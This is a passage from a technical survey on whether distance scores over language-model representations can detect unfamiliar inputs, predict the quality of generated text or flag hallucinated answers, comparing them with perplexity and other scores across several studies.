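D² = Σ_j (w_j · z̄ − w_j · μ)²

Here z̄ is the average token vector, μ is the mean for normal texts, and each w_j is a principal component divided by the standard deviation along it. AP-OOD replaces the equal weights in z̄ with attention weights, which depend on the direction w:

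a_s = exp(β w · z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w · z_t)

The pooled value for that direction is Σ_s a_s (w · z_s). Tokens that point along w count for more, and β controls how much more. With β = 0, all tokens count equally and the pooled value is the ordinary average.

In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of a normal text have products of 2 and −2 with w, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the pooled value is about 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text have a product of 0, so its pooled value is 0, and the two kinds of text are now easy to tell apart.

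The detector then does the following:

1. It pools the tokens of the new text separately for each direction w_j.
2. It pools all the tokens of the reference set in the same way, which gives a normal value for each direction.
3. It squares the difference between the two values and adds up the results over all directions.

The directions come from training on normal text, while the language model itself stays frozen. Training minimises

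average of d² over normal texts − Σ_j log ‖w_j‖²

where d² is the sum from the third step. The first term makes normal texts score low. The second prevents a trivial solution in which every w_j shrinks to zero and all texts score zero. The full method can also use several vectors for each direction.

Scoring each token before averaging, as Vazhentsev and colleagues do, would also separate the two kinds of text in the two-token example, so the example doesn't prove that attention is necessary.

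The results on real text are stronger evidence. Hofmann and colleagues used a summariser trained on BBC articles, as Ren and colleagues had. The table gives the share of OOD texts accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of BBC articles. Deep SVDD, the best earlier method on average, trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point.

| OOD text | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
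|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| 38 other news publishers | 64.0% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Chat dialogues | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.7% | 27.8% | 4.7% |

Nearly all the improvement is on news from other publishers, the near-OOD case. AP-OOD had about as many parameters as the covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis distance, so the improvement did not come from a larger detector.

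The gain was much smaller for a model that translates English into French. Across eight OOD collections, AP-OOD wrongly accepted an average of 70.4% of OOD texts when it used the output tokens, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, the best earlier method by this measure. Even with better pooling, some OOD text remained hard to detect. On legal text, AP-OOD's AUROC was 0.574, below the 0.642 of the Mahalanobis distance.

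### Flagging unusual prompts

A detector that reads representations can screen a prompt before a language model answers it. The model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything, so the representations already exist by then. Barkley and colleagues propose using them to decide whether to reject the prompt, send it to another system or let the model answer.

In a demonstration on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the local density detector ReSCOPED scored the average vector of the prompt so far after each token. It compared each score with a threshold that 99% of normal requests fall below. In the example, a known request's score fell below the threshold as the prompt went on, while an unknown request's score stayed above it for most of the prompt. Early scores were unstable because they depended on only a few tokens.

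One pair of requests is too few to show how well the gate would work in practice. ReSCOPED's AUROC on CLINC150 with this model was 0.900. If the scores of known and unknown requests follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that passes 99% of known requests would catch only about 30% of unknown ones.

A normal prompt is also hard to define for a general-purpose assistant. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers often keep their training data private, that the data cover an enormous range of subjects, and that training has several phases with different data. A company that runs a banking assistant can avoid this problem by using its own customers' requests as the reference set. The gate would then flag a harmless question about cooking, but it could miss a harmful request worded like an ordinary banking question.

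## Whether distance predicts the quality of generated text

A distance score measures how typical a text is of a reference set, not whether people prefer it to other texts. A dull summary can be more typical than an unusually clear one because it resembles thousands of others. A small distance is therefore evidence of quality only if the things that make a text unusual also tend to make it bad.

### When one direction carries the quality

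Distance can miss bad texts even when they differ consistently from good ones. Suppose each text's representation has 1,000 independent features with variance 1. Every feature has mean 0 for good texts, and the same is true for bad texts except that one feature has mean 3. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a good text from the mean of good texts averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds 3² = 9 to this average, so bad texts average 1,009, with almost the same standard deviation.

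If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a random bad text has a larger distance than a random good one is

AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / √(45² + 45²)) ≈ Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56

A score that measures only the position along the shifted direction does far better with the same representations:

AUROC = Φ(3 / √2) ≈ 0.98

The distance would reach 0.98 only if the shift were about 12 instead of 3, because the distance also adds up the random variation in the other 999 features. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a background set, which can cancel much of that noise. But it keeps the directions in which the background set differs from the reference set, and quality may vary along a different direction.

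Distance also doesn't show which way a text deviates. If excellent texts centred on −3 along the same direction, their squared distances would average 1,009, the same as for bad texts. Distance would then be no better than guessing at telling the two apart, while position along the direction would separate them almost perfectly. Finding that direction requires examples labelled by quality, which is what probes are trained on.

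### Ratings of a BBC-trained summariser

Ren and colleagues used distance both to detect unfamiliar text and to predict the quality of a model's output. For their summariser, they fitted one Gaussian to the representations of 10,000 BBC articles and another to those of the articles' human-written summaries. The input distance is how far a new article's representation is from the first Gaussian, and the output distance is how far the representation of the model's summary is from the second.

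Ren and colleagues fitted the background Gaussians to C4, a broad collection of English web pages. C4 has no human-written summaries, so they fitted the output background to summaries the model had written. They expected this to help detection, because such summaries may contain the defects that appear when the model works on unfamiliar text. They also trained a logistic regression to distinguish representations of BBC text from those of C4 text.

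The main alternative to distance was perplexity, which measures how surprised a language model is by a text. If the model gives probability p_t to the t-th of T tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_t)

For three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. These are the AUROCs for separating other sources from BBC articles:

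| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input distance, plain | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input distance, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output distance, plain | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output distance, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
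| Logistic regression on the output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Perplexity did worse than random guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model's summaries of them tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. The relative distances worked well on every source.

For the quality test, people rated 100 summaries from each of four sources, considering how informative, faithful to the article and fluent each one was. The average ratings out of 5 were 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues. The next table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the ratings, with signs set so that a positive value means the score ranks better summaries higher:

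| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chat | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input distance, relative | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output distance, relative | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Logistic regression on the output | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Consistency checker | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
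| Perplexity and output distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both distances, regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

On BBC articles, the relative output distance had a tau of 0.053. With 100 texts, a score unrelated to quality would have a tau between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 95% of tests, so this result is indistinguishable from zero. Across all four sources, the same score had a tau of 0.385, higher than perplexity's 0.300.

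### How separating domains produces a correlation

A score can have a high overall tau even if it doesn't rank texts by quality within any domain. Suppose there are two domains of 50 texts each, and every text in the first is better than every text in the second. A score that separates the domains perfectly but orders the texts within each one at random has an expected tau of about 0.5 overall and zero within each domain.

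The 100 texts form 4,950 pairs, and 2,500 of these contain one text from each domain. The score orders all 2,500 correctly. It gets about half of the other 2,450 right and half wrong, which cancel out, so

tau ≈ 2,500 / 4,950 ≈ 0.505

This is higher than any value in the table above, although the score contains no information about which texts are better within a domain. If the unfamiliar domain were the better one, the same score would have a tau of −0.505.

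In Ren and colleagues' test, 60,000 of the 79,800 pairs compare summaries from different sources. If we ignore ties, the overall tau is a weighted average of the agreement within sources and between them. The relative input distance has an average tau of only 0.03 within sources, which contributes less than 0.01 to its overall 0.336. Nearly all of the correlation therefore arises because the summaries get worse as the sources get less like BBC news.

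The relative output distance also correlates with quality within a single source. Within the chat dialogues, its tau was 0.314, compared with 0.068 for perplexity. This may be partly because the summariser's failures on unfamiliar inputs are unusual. Ren and colleagues point out that repetitive or irrelevant summaries look very different from the human-written ones. On BBC articles, the model probably makes fewer such errors and more subtle ones. A summary that gives a prison sentence as ten years instead of two may have almost the same average vector as the correct version.

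The logistic regression was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.989 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but it was one of the worst predictors of quality, with an overall tau of 0.213. It gave similar scores to news from outlets other than the BBC and to far-OOD text, while the relative distance placed other news between the BBC articles and the far-OOD text. The relative distance fitted the quality ratings better because the model's summaries of other news were nearly as good as its BBC summaries.

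Adding perplexity to distance helped because the two scores are wrong in different cases. One way to combine them is to add their percentile ranks, so a summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 110. The other is a linear regression, which reached the highest overall tau, 0.422. The regression needed some information about quality, because it was fitted on 10% of the data to predict how many words each summary shared with a human-written one.

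Neither combination beat perplexity alone on BBC articles. The consistency checker, a separate model that estimates whether a summary follows from its article, scored highest on them, at 0.337.

### Selective generation

A score that separates two domains but can't rank texts by quality within either can still be useful if a system receives inputs from both. Suppose the average rating is 4 in the better domain and 2 in the other, with equally many texts in each. Withholding the worst-scored half of the outputs raises the average from 3 to 4. Withholding more doesn't change the expected average, because the score can't rank the remaining texts. If all inputs come from the better domain, the score doesn't help.

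Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern when they withheld summaries in order of the combined rank score. The system withheld the Reddit and chat summaries first and kept all the BBC and CNN summaries until it was withholding more than 30% of its outputs. At almost every rate of withholding, the remaining summaries had a higher average rating with the combined scores than with any single score.

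The benefit depends on unfamiliar inputs having worse outputs, which Darrin and colleagues tested with translation models. They set each detector's threshold so that about 80% of normal inputs passed, then measured the quality of the remaining translations with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a human translation. Without filtering, the scores were:

| Unfamiliar inputs | BLEU, normal inputs | BLEU, unfamiliar inputs |
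|---|---|---|
| Another domain | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| Another language | 60.5 | 18.3 |

Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed about 60% of the unfamiliar inputs, both when they were in another language and when they came from another domain. This filtering raised the overall BLEU by 5.2 points in the first case but lowered it by 0.7 in the second, because the discarded translations were nearly as good as the normal ones. A filter based on the output's likelihood removed only 24.2% of the inputs from other domains but raised the overall BLEU by 4.7 points.

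Some detectors discarded translations that were better, on average, than the ones they kept. With a reference set, RAINPROOF removed 63.1% of inputs from other domains. The translations of the remaining inputs had an average BLEU of 37.4, compared with 43.3 before filtering. The version without a reference set detected inputs from other domains about equally well by AUROC, but filtering with it raised the average BLEU to 46.2.

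### Translation from English to French

Distance also did worse than perplexity in Ren and colleagues' translation experiments. They measured quality with BLEURT, a neural network that grades translations and agrees with people better than word-overlap measures do. The test covered ten sets of sentences, including one held out from the training domain. These are the values of tau:

| Score | Training domain | All ten sets |
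|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Input distance, relative | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Output distance, relative | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| COMET | 0.184 | 0.336 |
| Perplexity and input distance, ranks added | 0.321 | 0.361 |

Combining distance with perplexity did slightly better than COMET across all ten sets, even though COMET is a large model trained on human ratings of translations. But distance was weak by itself. The input version's tau within individual sets ranged from −0.071 to 0.197, while perplexity's ranged from 0.222 to 0.389.

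Distance also predicted differences in quality between datasets less well for translation than for summarization, because the model did not always translate unfamiliar sentences worse. The relative input distance distinguished 2014 news from the training domain with an AUROC of 0.798, but the model translated this news better than the held-out sentences, with an average BLEURT score of 0.731 compared with 0.674.

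In other sets, distance and average quality went together. The Koran translations had the lowest average quality, at 0.491, and the distance detected the verses with an AUROC of 0.957. Legal texts had the highest, at 0.781, and their detection AUROC was 0.389, which means their distances were generally smaller than those of the held-out sentences. Ren and colleagues found that legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other set. Even on the Koran, though, distance could not identify the better translations, with a tau among the verses of −0.071, compared with 0.222 for perplexity.

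### Why the most probable text is not the best

Perplexity also measures typicality, since it is low when a text is probable under the model. If quality always rose with probability, a generator could produce its best text by searching for the most probable one. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* by asking 146 people to rate 100 texts with a wide range of probabilities under a language model.

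The ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell. If these texts had 30 tokens, as in the study's main experiment, this peak corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' 2015 season, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was reasonable, while a much more probable one, at −14, mostly repeated the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. Texts beyond the turning point account for less than 0.5% of the total probability, so ordinary sampling rarely produces them. The trap therefore mainly affects systems that search for highly probable text, and perplexity can still be a useful guide to the quality of sampled texts.

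*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) explains the turning point using information content, which is the negative logarithm of a text's probability. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 70. Using natural logarithms, the all-heads sequence has an information content of 36, while the probability-weighted average over all sequences, called the entropy, is 61. The most probable sequence can therefore be very unlike what the coin usually produces.

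Meister and colleagues propose that human-like text has an information content close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much more information is hard to process, and text with much less is dull. To test this, they generated stories and news summaries from language models, using several methods of choosing the next token, and had five people rate each text. The information content of the best-rated texts fell within one standard deviation of the model's entropy more often than that of random samples did. The worst-rated texts tended to have too little information.

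A score based on this idea would penalise deviations in both directions, like the local detector ReSCOPED, which also flags inputs that lie too close to the mean. But it would still measure whether a text is normal, and Meister and colleagues treat being human-like as necessary but not sufficient for high quality.

### Comparisons between texts and between collections

The relationship between probability and quality can even reverse when the comparison is between collections instead of individual texts. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied models trained on human preferences. In theory, such training turns the original model's probability p(y) for a text y into

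q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the score from a reward model, β is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

In any large sample from q, the average of log q(y) is close to the negative entropy of q, which is fixed. Since log Z is also fixed, the average of log p(y) plus the average of r(y)/β must be nearly constant across such samples. With β = 1, if one sample's average log p(y) is 5 lower than another's, its average reward will be about 5 higher.

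Tan and colleagues generated 2,000 texts with each of 25 sampling settings and then resampled them into many collections. Across individual texts, log-probability and reward had a positive rank correlation of 0.38. Across collections, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93. As in the two-domain example, a correlation computed on one grouping of the texts may not hold for another. A reward model produced the quality scores, so the experiment doesn't establish how people would have rated the texts.

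### Does preference training reward predictable text?

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour responses that are more probable under a base model, even when the responses are equally correct. Some of the correlation between perplexity and ratings may therefore reflect a real preference for typical text.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that when language models chose between two responses, a response was more likely to win if the judge gave it a higher probability. Accounting for this reduced the judges' apparent preference for models from their own family by 61%. If a study uses model judges instead of people, perplexity may therefore look like a better measure of quality than it is.

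The effect can also be small. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training on example answers and then on human preferences. Each version wrote short stories and judged stories by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable to an outside model, reducing surprise per token by 7.0% to 9.2% in one family and 24% to 25% in the other.

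When the judges were asked which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one hardly changed, and the estimated increase was less than one percentage point for every trained judge. The test used only ten story prompts, so Nik Khah and Bahreini could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

They also found that perplexity can be misleadingly high for short texts, because the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict and make up much of a short text's average. A story consisting only of the word "Silence" had an average surprise of 6.2 per token. By comparison, the base models' stories averaged about 2 under the final method, which put the writing prompt in front of each story before scoring it and averaged over the story's tokens only.

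### MAUVE and collections of text

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, use representations to compare a whole collection of generated texts with a whole collection of human ones. A generator can go wrong by writing things that people would not, such as endless repetitions, or by failing to write things that people do. MAUVE measures both kinds of error as follows:

1. Run all the texts through a language model to get one vector for each.
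2. Sort the vectors into clusters.
3. Compute the share of human texts in each cluster, P, and the share of generated texts, Q.
4. Compare P and Q with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(Q | R) = Σ_j Q_j log(Q_j / R_j)

This is large if the generator often writes texts that are rare in the mixture. KL(P | R) is large if it misses texts that people write. Comparing P and Q directly could give an infinite result, because one of them may be zero in a cluster where the other is not. Each λ gives a point with the coordinates

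(exp(−c · KL(Q | R)), exp(−c · KL(P | R)))

where c is a positive scaling constant. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve through these points, and it equals 1 only if P and Q are identical.

Suppose human texts are split equally between two clusters, and all generated texts fall in the first. With λ = 1/2, the mixture has weight 0.75 on the first cluster and 0.25 on the second. The divergences from the mixture are 0.29 for the generated texts and 0.14 for the human ones, so with c = 1 the point is (0.75, 0.87).

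MAUVE cannot grade a single text. One text falls in one cluster, so Q would be 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Every text in that cluster would therefore get the same score, which would depend on how common the cluster is among human texts.

Even for a collection of texts, matching human text is different from being good. Suppose 30% of human texts are excellent and 70% are ordinary, and the two kinds form separate clusters. A generator that produced only excellent texts would get a lower MAUVE score than one that produced both kinds in the human proportions.

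Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE agreed with human judgements of quality. Their generators included GPT-2, a 2019 model whose output often fell short of human writing, so text closer to human writing was usually better. This is less likely to be true for stronger generators. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), ten annotators chose between a human-written text, two machine-written versions and none of these. They preferred the human text in only about half of cases, and the Russian and Arabic annotators tended to prefer machine text.

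### General-purpose language models

Distance has been less useful for general-purpose models, which have no narrow training domain like BBC news. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) tested many scores on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 means random discarding, and considered discarding up to half of the outputs. Word overlap with human summaries measured quality in the first column, and COMET did so in the other two:

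| Score | BBC summaries | French to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.19 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Each column contains a single dataset, so a score gains nothing from separating domains, and the distances perform about the same as random discarding. This agrees with the tau of 0.053 on BBC articles in Ren and colleagues' summarisation test.

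Using perplexity to decide what to discard helped for translation, but for summaries of BBC articles it did worse than discarding at random. In the earlier test on the same collection of articles, perplexity correlated with human ratings (tau = 0.256). The results differ partly because the earlier model was trained to write BBC summaries and people graded its output, whereas the later test used a word-overlap measure. Perplexity, like distance, therefore needs to be checked against ratings for each new model and task.

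Ren, who led the 2022 study, moved away from distance in a follow-up with Zhao and colleagues, *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave two practical reasons: the training data are too vast to describe with a reference distribution, and extracting representations from a deployed system takes a lot of engineering. They instead asked the model whether its own answers were correct, and used the probability it gave to the word "Yes" as the score.

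On questions that invite common misconceptions, this score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.738 for Google's PaLM 2. The total log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.398, partly because it penalises long answers, and averaging over tokens raised the AUROC only to 0.501. Self-grading did not work with GPT-3, for which the same "Yes" score had an AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

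## Spotting wrong answers from large language models

A language model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Canberra" or "Sydney". Both are large Australian cities, and the model produces both answers in the same way, by choosing tokens according to its probabilities, so there is no particular reason to expect the wrong answer to have an unusual representation. The BBC summariser's worst failures were easier to detect because they came from unfamiliar articles and often didn't resemble summaries.

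Researchers call fabricated or unsupported content a hallucination. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that contrastive training leads sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a whole text into one vector, to group texts by similarity rather than truth. They therefore can't detect a false answer that closely resembles a well-supported one. *Grad Detect* (2026) used gradients, which describe how training on an answer would change the model. This method distinguished refusals from answers almost perfectly, but it separated correct answers from incorrect ones much less well.

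A false answer might still differ from other answers to the same question. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) starts from the idea that if a model answers a question many times, the correct answers are similar to each other while the false ones vary. Checking an answer this way requires generating extra answers, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

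### Token distances and a reference set of correct answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues wanted a distance score that works on a single answer. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion on eleven datasets of summaries and questions. They first represented each answer by one average vector, as Ren and colleagues had done. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances then had a PRR near or below zero on most datasets, so discarding answers by distance was no better than discarding them at random. The distances worked better on a set of school mathematics problems, but still no better than sequence probability, the probability that the model gave to its whole answer. Taking the average vector from an inner layer didn't help.

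They then scored each token separately. If h_t is the vector of the t-th of T tokens at some layer, the answer's score at that layer is

S = (1/T) Σ_t (h_t − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h_t − μ)

where μ and V are the mean and covariance of the reference tokens at the same layer. This worked better than the distance between average vectors on every dataset except a set of dialogue summaries, where all the distances performed about equally. The best layer was now usually in the middle of the network.

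Vazhentsev and colleagues next changed the reference set. A general-purpose model's training data would be a poor choice even if they were available, because the model may perform badly on parts of them. The researchers therefore used the model's own answers to a set of training questions and kept only the good ones. Short answers had to match the known answer exactly. Most longer ones had to score above 0.3 on AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another. Leaving out the bad answers consistently improved the token distances, raising the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions from MedQUAD and on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

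On MedQUAD, a threshold of 0.3 worked much better than the other values tried, probably because a lower threshold lets in wrong answers and a higher one excludes correct answers.

### From anomaly detection to grading

These distances still treat every departure from the reference set as a bad sign. Vazhentsev and colleagues' final method learns from labelled answers which departures matter:

1. Split the labelled answers into two parts.
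2. Fit a mean and covariance for each layer to the correct answers in the first part.
3. Compute the distances at every layer for the answers in the second part, and reduce them to ten principal components.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts an answer's quality from these components.
5. Fit the means and covariances again, using the correct answers from both parts.

The split is needed because an answer used to fit the covariance would have an artificially small distance.

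The regression can use patterns that an anomaly score would miss. Suppose correct answers have distances of 4 at layer 10 and 7 at layer 30, and wrong answers have the reverse. Both sum to 11, so adding the distances can't separate them. A regression that subtracts the layer 30 distance from the layer 10 distance gives −3 for correct answers and 3 for wrong ones, so a larger distance at layer 30 counts as evidence that an answer is correct.

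*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence in being right. It defines uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which has no correct value to compare it with, whereas confidence in being right can only be judged against a known answer. Measuring the distance to a set of unlabelled answers also requires no knowledge of what is correct. Restricting the reference set to correct answers uses labels to define normal, but the score is still a distance from normal. A regression fitted on labels to weigh those distances for or against an answer is a supervised grader with distances as its inputs.

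The grader worked best when combined with sequence probability. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1, the regression on relative distances had a PRR of 0.251, slightly below the 0.277 for sequence probability. Adding sequence probability as an input to the regression raised the PRR to 0.353.

The distances helped more on some tasks than on others. On the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, the combination reached 0.816, compared with 0.405 for probability alone. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, it reached 0.702, only slightly above the 0.687 for probability alone. The distances helped most on summaries of BBC articles. When summary quality was measured by word overlap with a human summary, sequence probability had a PRR of −0.343, while the regression on distances alone had 0.389. The regression's PRR was only 0.181 when quality was measured with AlignScore.

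The method added 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that generate several answers for comparison added 315% to 700%. It worked well with a few hundred labelled answers on most datasets.

### Losses on unseen tasks

A grader trained on one kind of question may do badly on another. For each of five datasets, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on 400 examples from each of the other datasets and none from the one being tested. They also tested a hybrid, which combines the regression on distances with sequence probability by a separate rule. These are the PRRs for Llama 3.1:

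| Test data | Sequence probability | Regression, same task | Regression, other tasks | Hybrid, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| Science questions | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

On TruthfulQA, the regression's PRR fell from 0.353 to 0.122, less than half the PRR of sequence probability, which needs no training. The regression also fell below sequence probability on MedQUAD. The hybrid avoided these losses, but on the first three datasets it was within about 0.01 of sequence probability, so the distances added almost nothing. They did help on the science questions and MMLU, even though the training data for the MMLU test contained no multiple-choice questions.

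A probe trained directly on the representations had a PRR below 0.13 on all five unseen tasks, so the distances generalized better than the representations themselves. The models had at most 9 billion parameters. Vazhentsev and colleagues advise caution when applying the method to data unlike its training data.

They also tried to find false claims within longer texts by Mistral 7B. The regression on distances had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.620 for the probability of the claim. A more elaborate method, claim-conditioned probability, reached 0.716. It takes the tokens the model might have written instead and measures how much of their probability belongs to ones that would contradict the claim. Combining this method with the distances raised the AUROC to as much as 0.750.

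### A comparison of 46 scores

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores in 12 settings, covering four tasks with each of three models. In the first task, the model answers from supplied documents, and human annotators marked any statement that the documents don't support. The other three tasks are short questions about Wikipedia articles, long answers on similar subjects, and questions about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say that the thing is unknown. A larger language model judged the answers in those three tasks.

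The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 settings, and so was the relative Mahalanobis distance. A version designed to be less sensitive to outliers was among the bottom five in seven. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged over the three models:

| Score | Supplied documents | Short answers | Long answers | Non-existent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
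| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that the distances fail because they measure how typical an answer is, and a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as the other answers. The choice of reference data, background data and layer may also matter, they add. They advise against using these distances without first testing them on the task.

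No score worked well everywhere. The ranking of the scores changed almost completely from task to task, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks. On the task with supplied documents, counting tokens did as well as any of the 46 scores. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers on that task and 85% of the longest fifth.

Agnimo and colleagues used old, small models, Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, because the human annotations cover only answers from a fixed set of models, and these were the small open ones. The models got 57% to 96% of their answers wrong, depending on the setting. A current model would get many more of these questions right, which could change how well the distances perform.

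### Reconciling the two studies

Both studies found that the distance between average vectors doesn't work for spotting wrong answers. Agnimo and colleagues fitted it to each task's training answers and don't mention removing the wrong ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results by scoring tokens separately, keeping only correct answers in the reference set, and fitting a regression to quality labels. Agnimo and colleagues didn't test that method, so their results suggest only that the plain distance isn't a safe default.

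The reference set may also explain why many of the AUROCs are below 0.5, which means that wrong answers tended to score as more normal than correct ones. Suppose 90% of the reference answers are wrong and have a value of 1 along some direction, while the correct 10% have a value of −1. The mean is 0.8, so a wrong answer is 0.2 away from it and a correct one is 1.8 away. If the reference set contained only correct answers, the mean would be −1 and wrong answers would be farther from it than correct ones.

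This can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was lowest on the task with supplied documents, where the models made the fewest errors. Answer length may also contribute. If token vectors vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, the standard deviation of their average is 0.2 for 25 tokens and 0.05 for 400. Long answers therefore tend to lie closer to the mean, and on this task long answers contained more hallucinations.

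An AUROC of 0.27 is still informative, because reversing the score would raise it to 0.73, higher than any of the 46 scores on that task. But reversing the score would not help with the short answers, where the AUROC was 0.50, and deciding whether to reverse it requires labelled answers. The regression on quality labels can make this correction automatically.

The covariance estimate was probably poor as well. Each task had about 1,000 training answers, and averaging gives one vector per answer. That is too few vectors for the 4,096 features of the two 7-billion-parameter models. Scoring tokens separately gives far more vectors, although vectors from the same answer are not independent.

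Another of Agnimo and colleagues' results supports this. They tested a score that averages an answer's percentiles for perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, both relative to the training answers. On all four tasks, its mean AUROC matched that of perplexity alone to two decimal places. This would happen if nearly every new answer had a larger Mahalanobis distance than every training answer, because those new answers would all have a distance percentile of 100.

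### Distance between the prompt and the answer

Comparing an answer with a reference set of past answers reveals little about whether it fits the document the model was given. In *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) use the prompt as the reference instead. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. If an answer adds something the documents don't contain, its token vectors should differ more from those of the prompt.

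They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two groups of vectors through a similarity function:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖₁ / σ)

Here ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' numbers, and σ sets the scale. The squared MMD is

MMD² = average k within the prompt + average k within the answer − 2 · average k between them

The averages within each group leave out comparisons of a token with itself. Suppose each token has a single number, σ is 1, and the prompt's tokens are at 0 and 1. If the answer's tokens are at 3 and 4, the result is 0.37 + 0.37 − 2 · 0.06, or about 0.61. If they are at 0.5 and 1.5, it is about −0.29. (This estimate can be negative when the groups are very similar.)

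Short answers can have a large MMD by chance. The method therefore recalculates the MMD 2,048 times with random weights on the tokens, to estimate how large it tends to be when the two groups don't really differ. The weights of neighbouring tokens are correlated, as the tokens themselves are. The anomaly score is the share of the recalculated values that fall below the original MMD.

The vectors come from attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. Oblovatny and colleagues use labelled examples to choose up to six heads that separate hallucinated answers from supported ones. The distance itself is unsupervised, but the choice of where to measure it isn't. These are the AUROCs:

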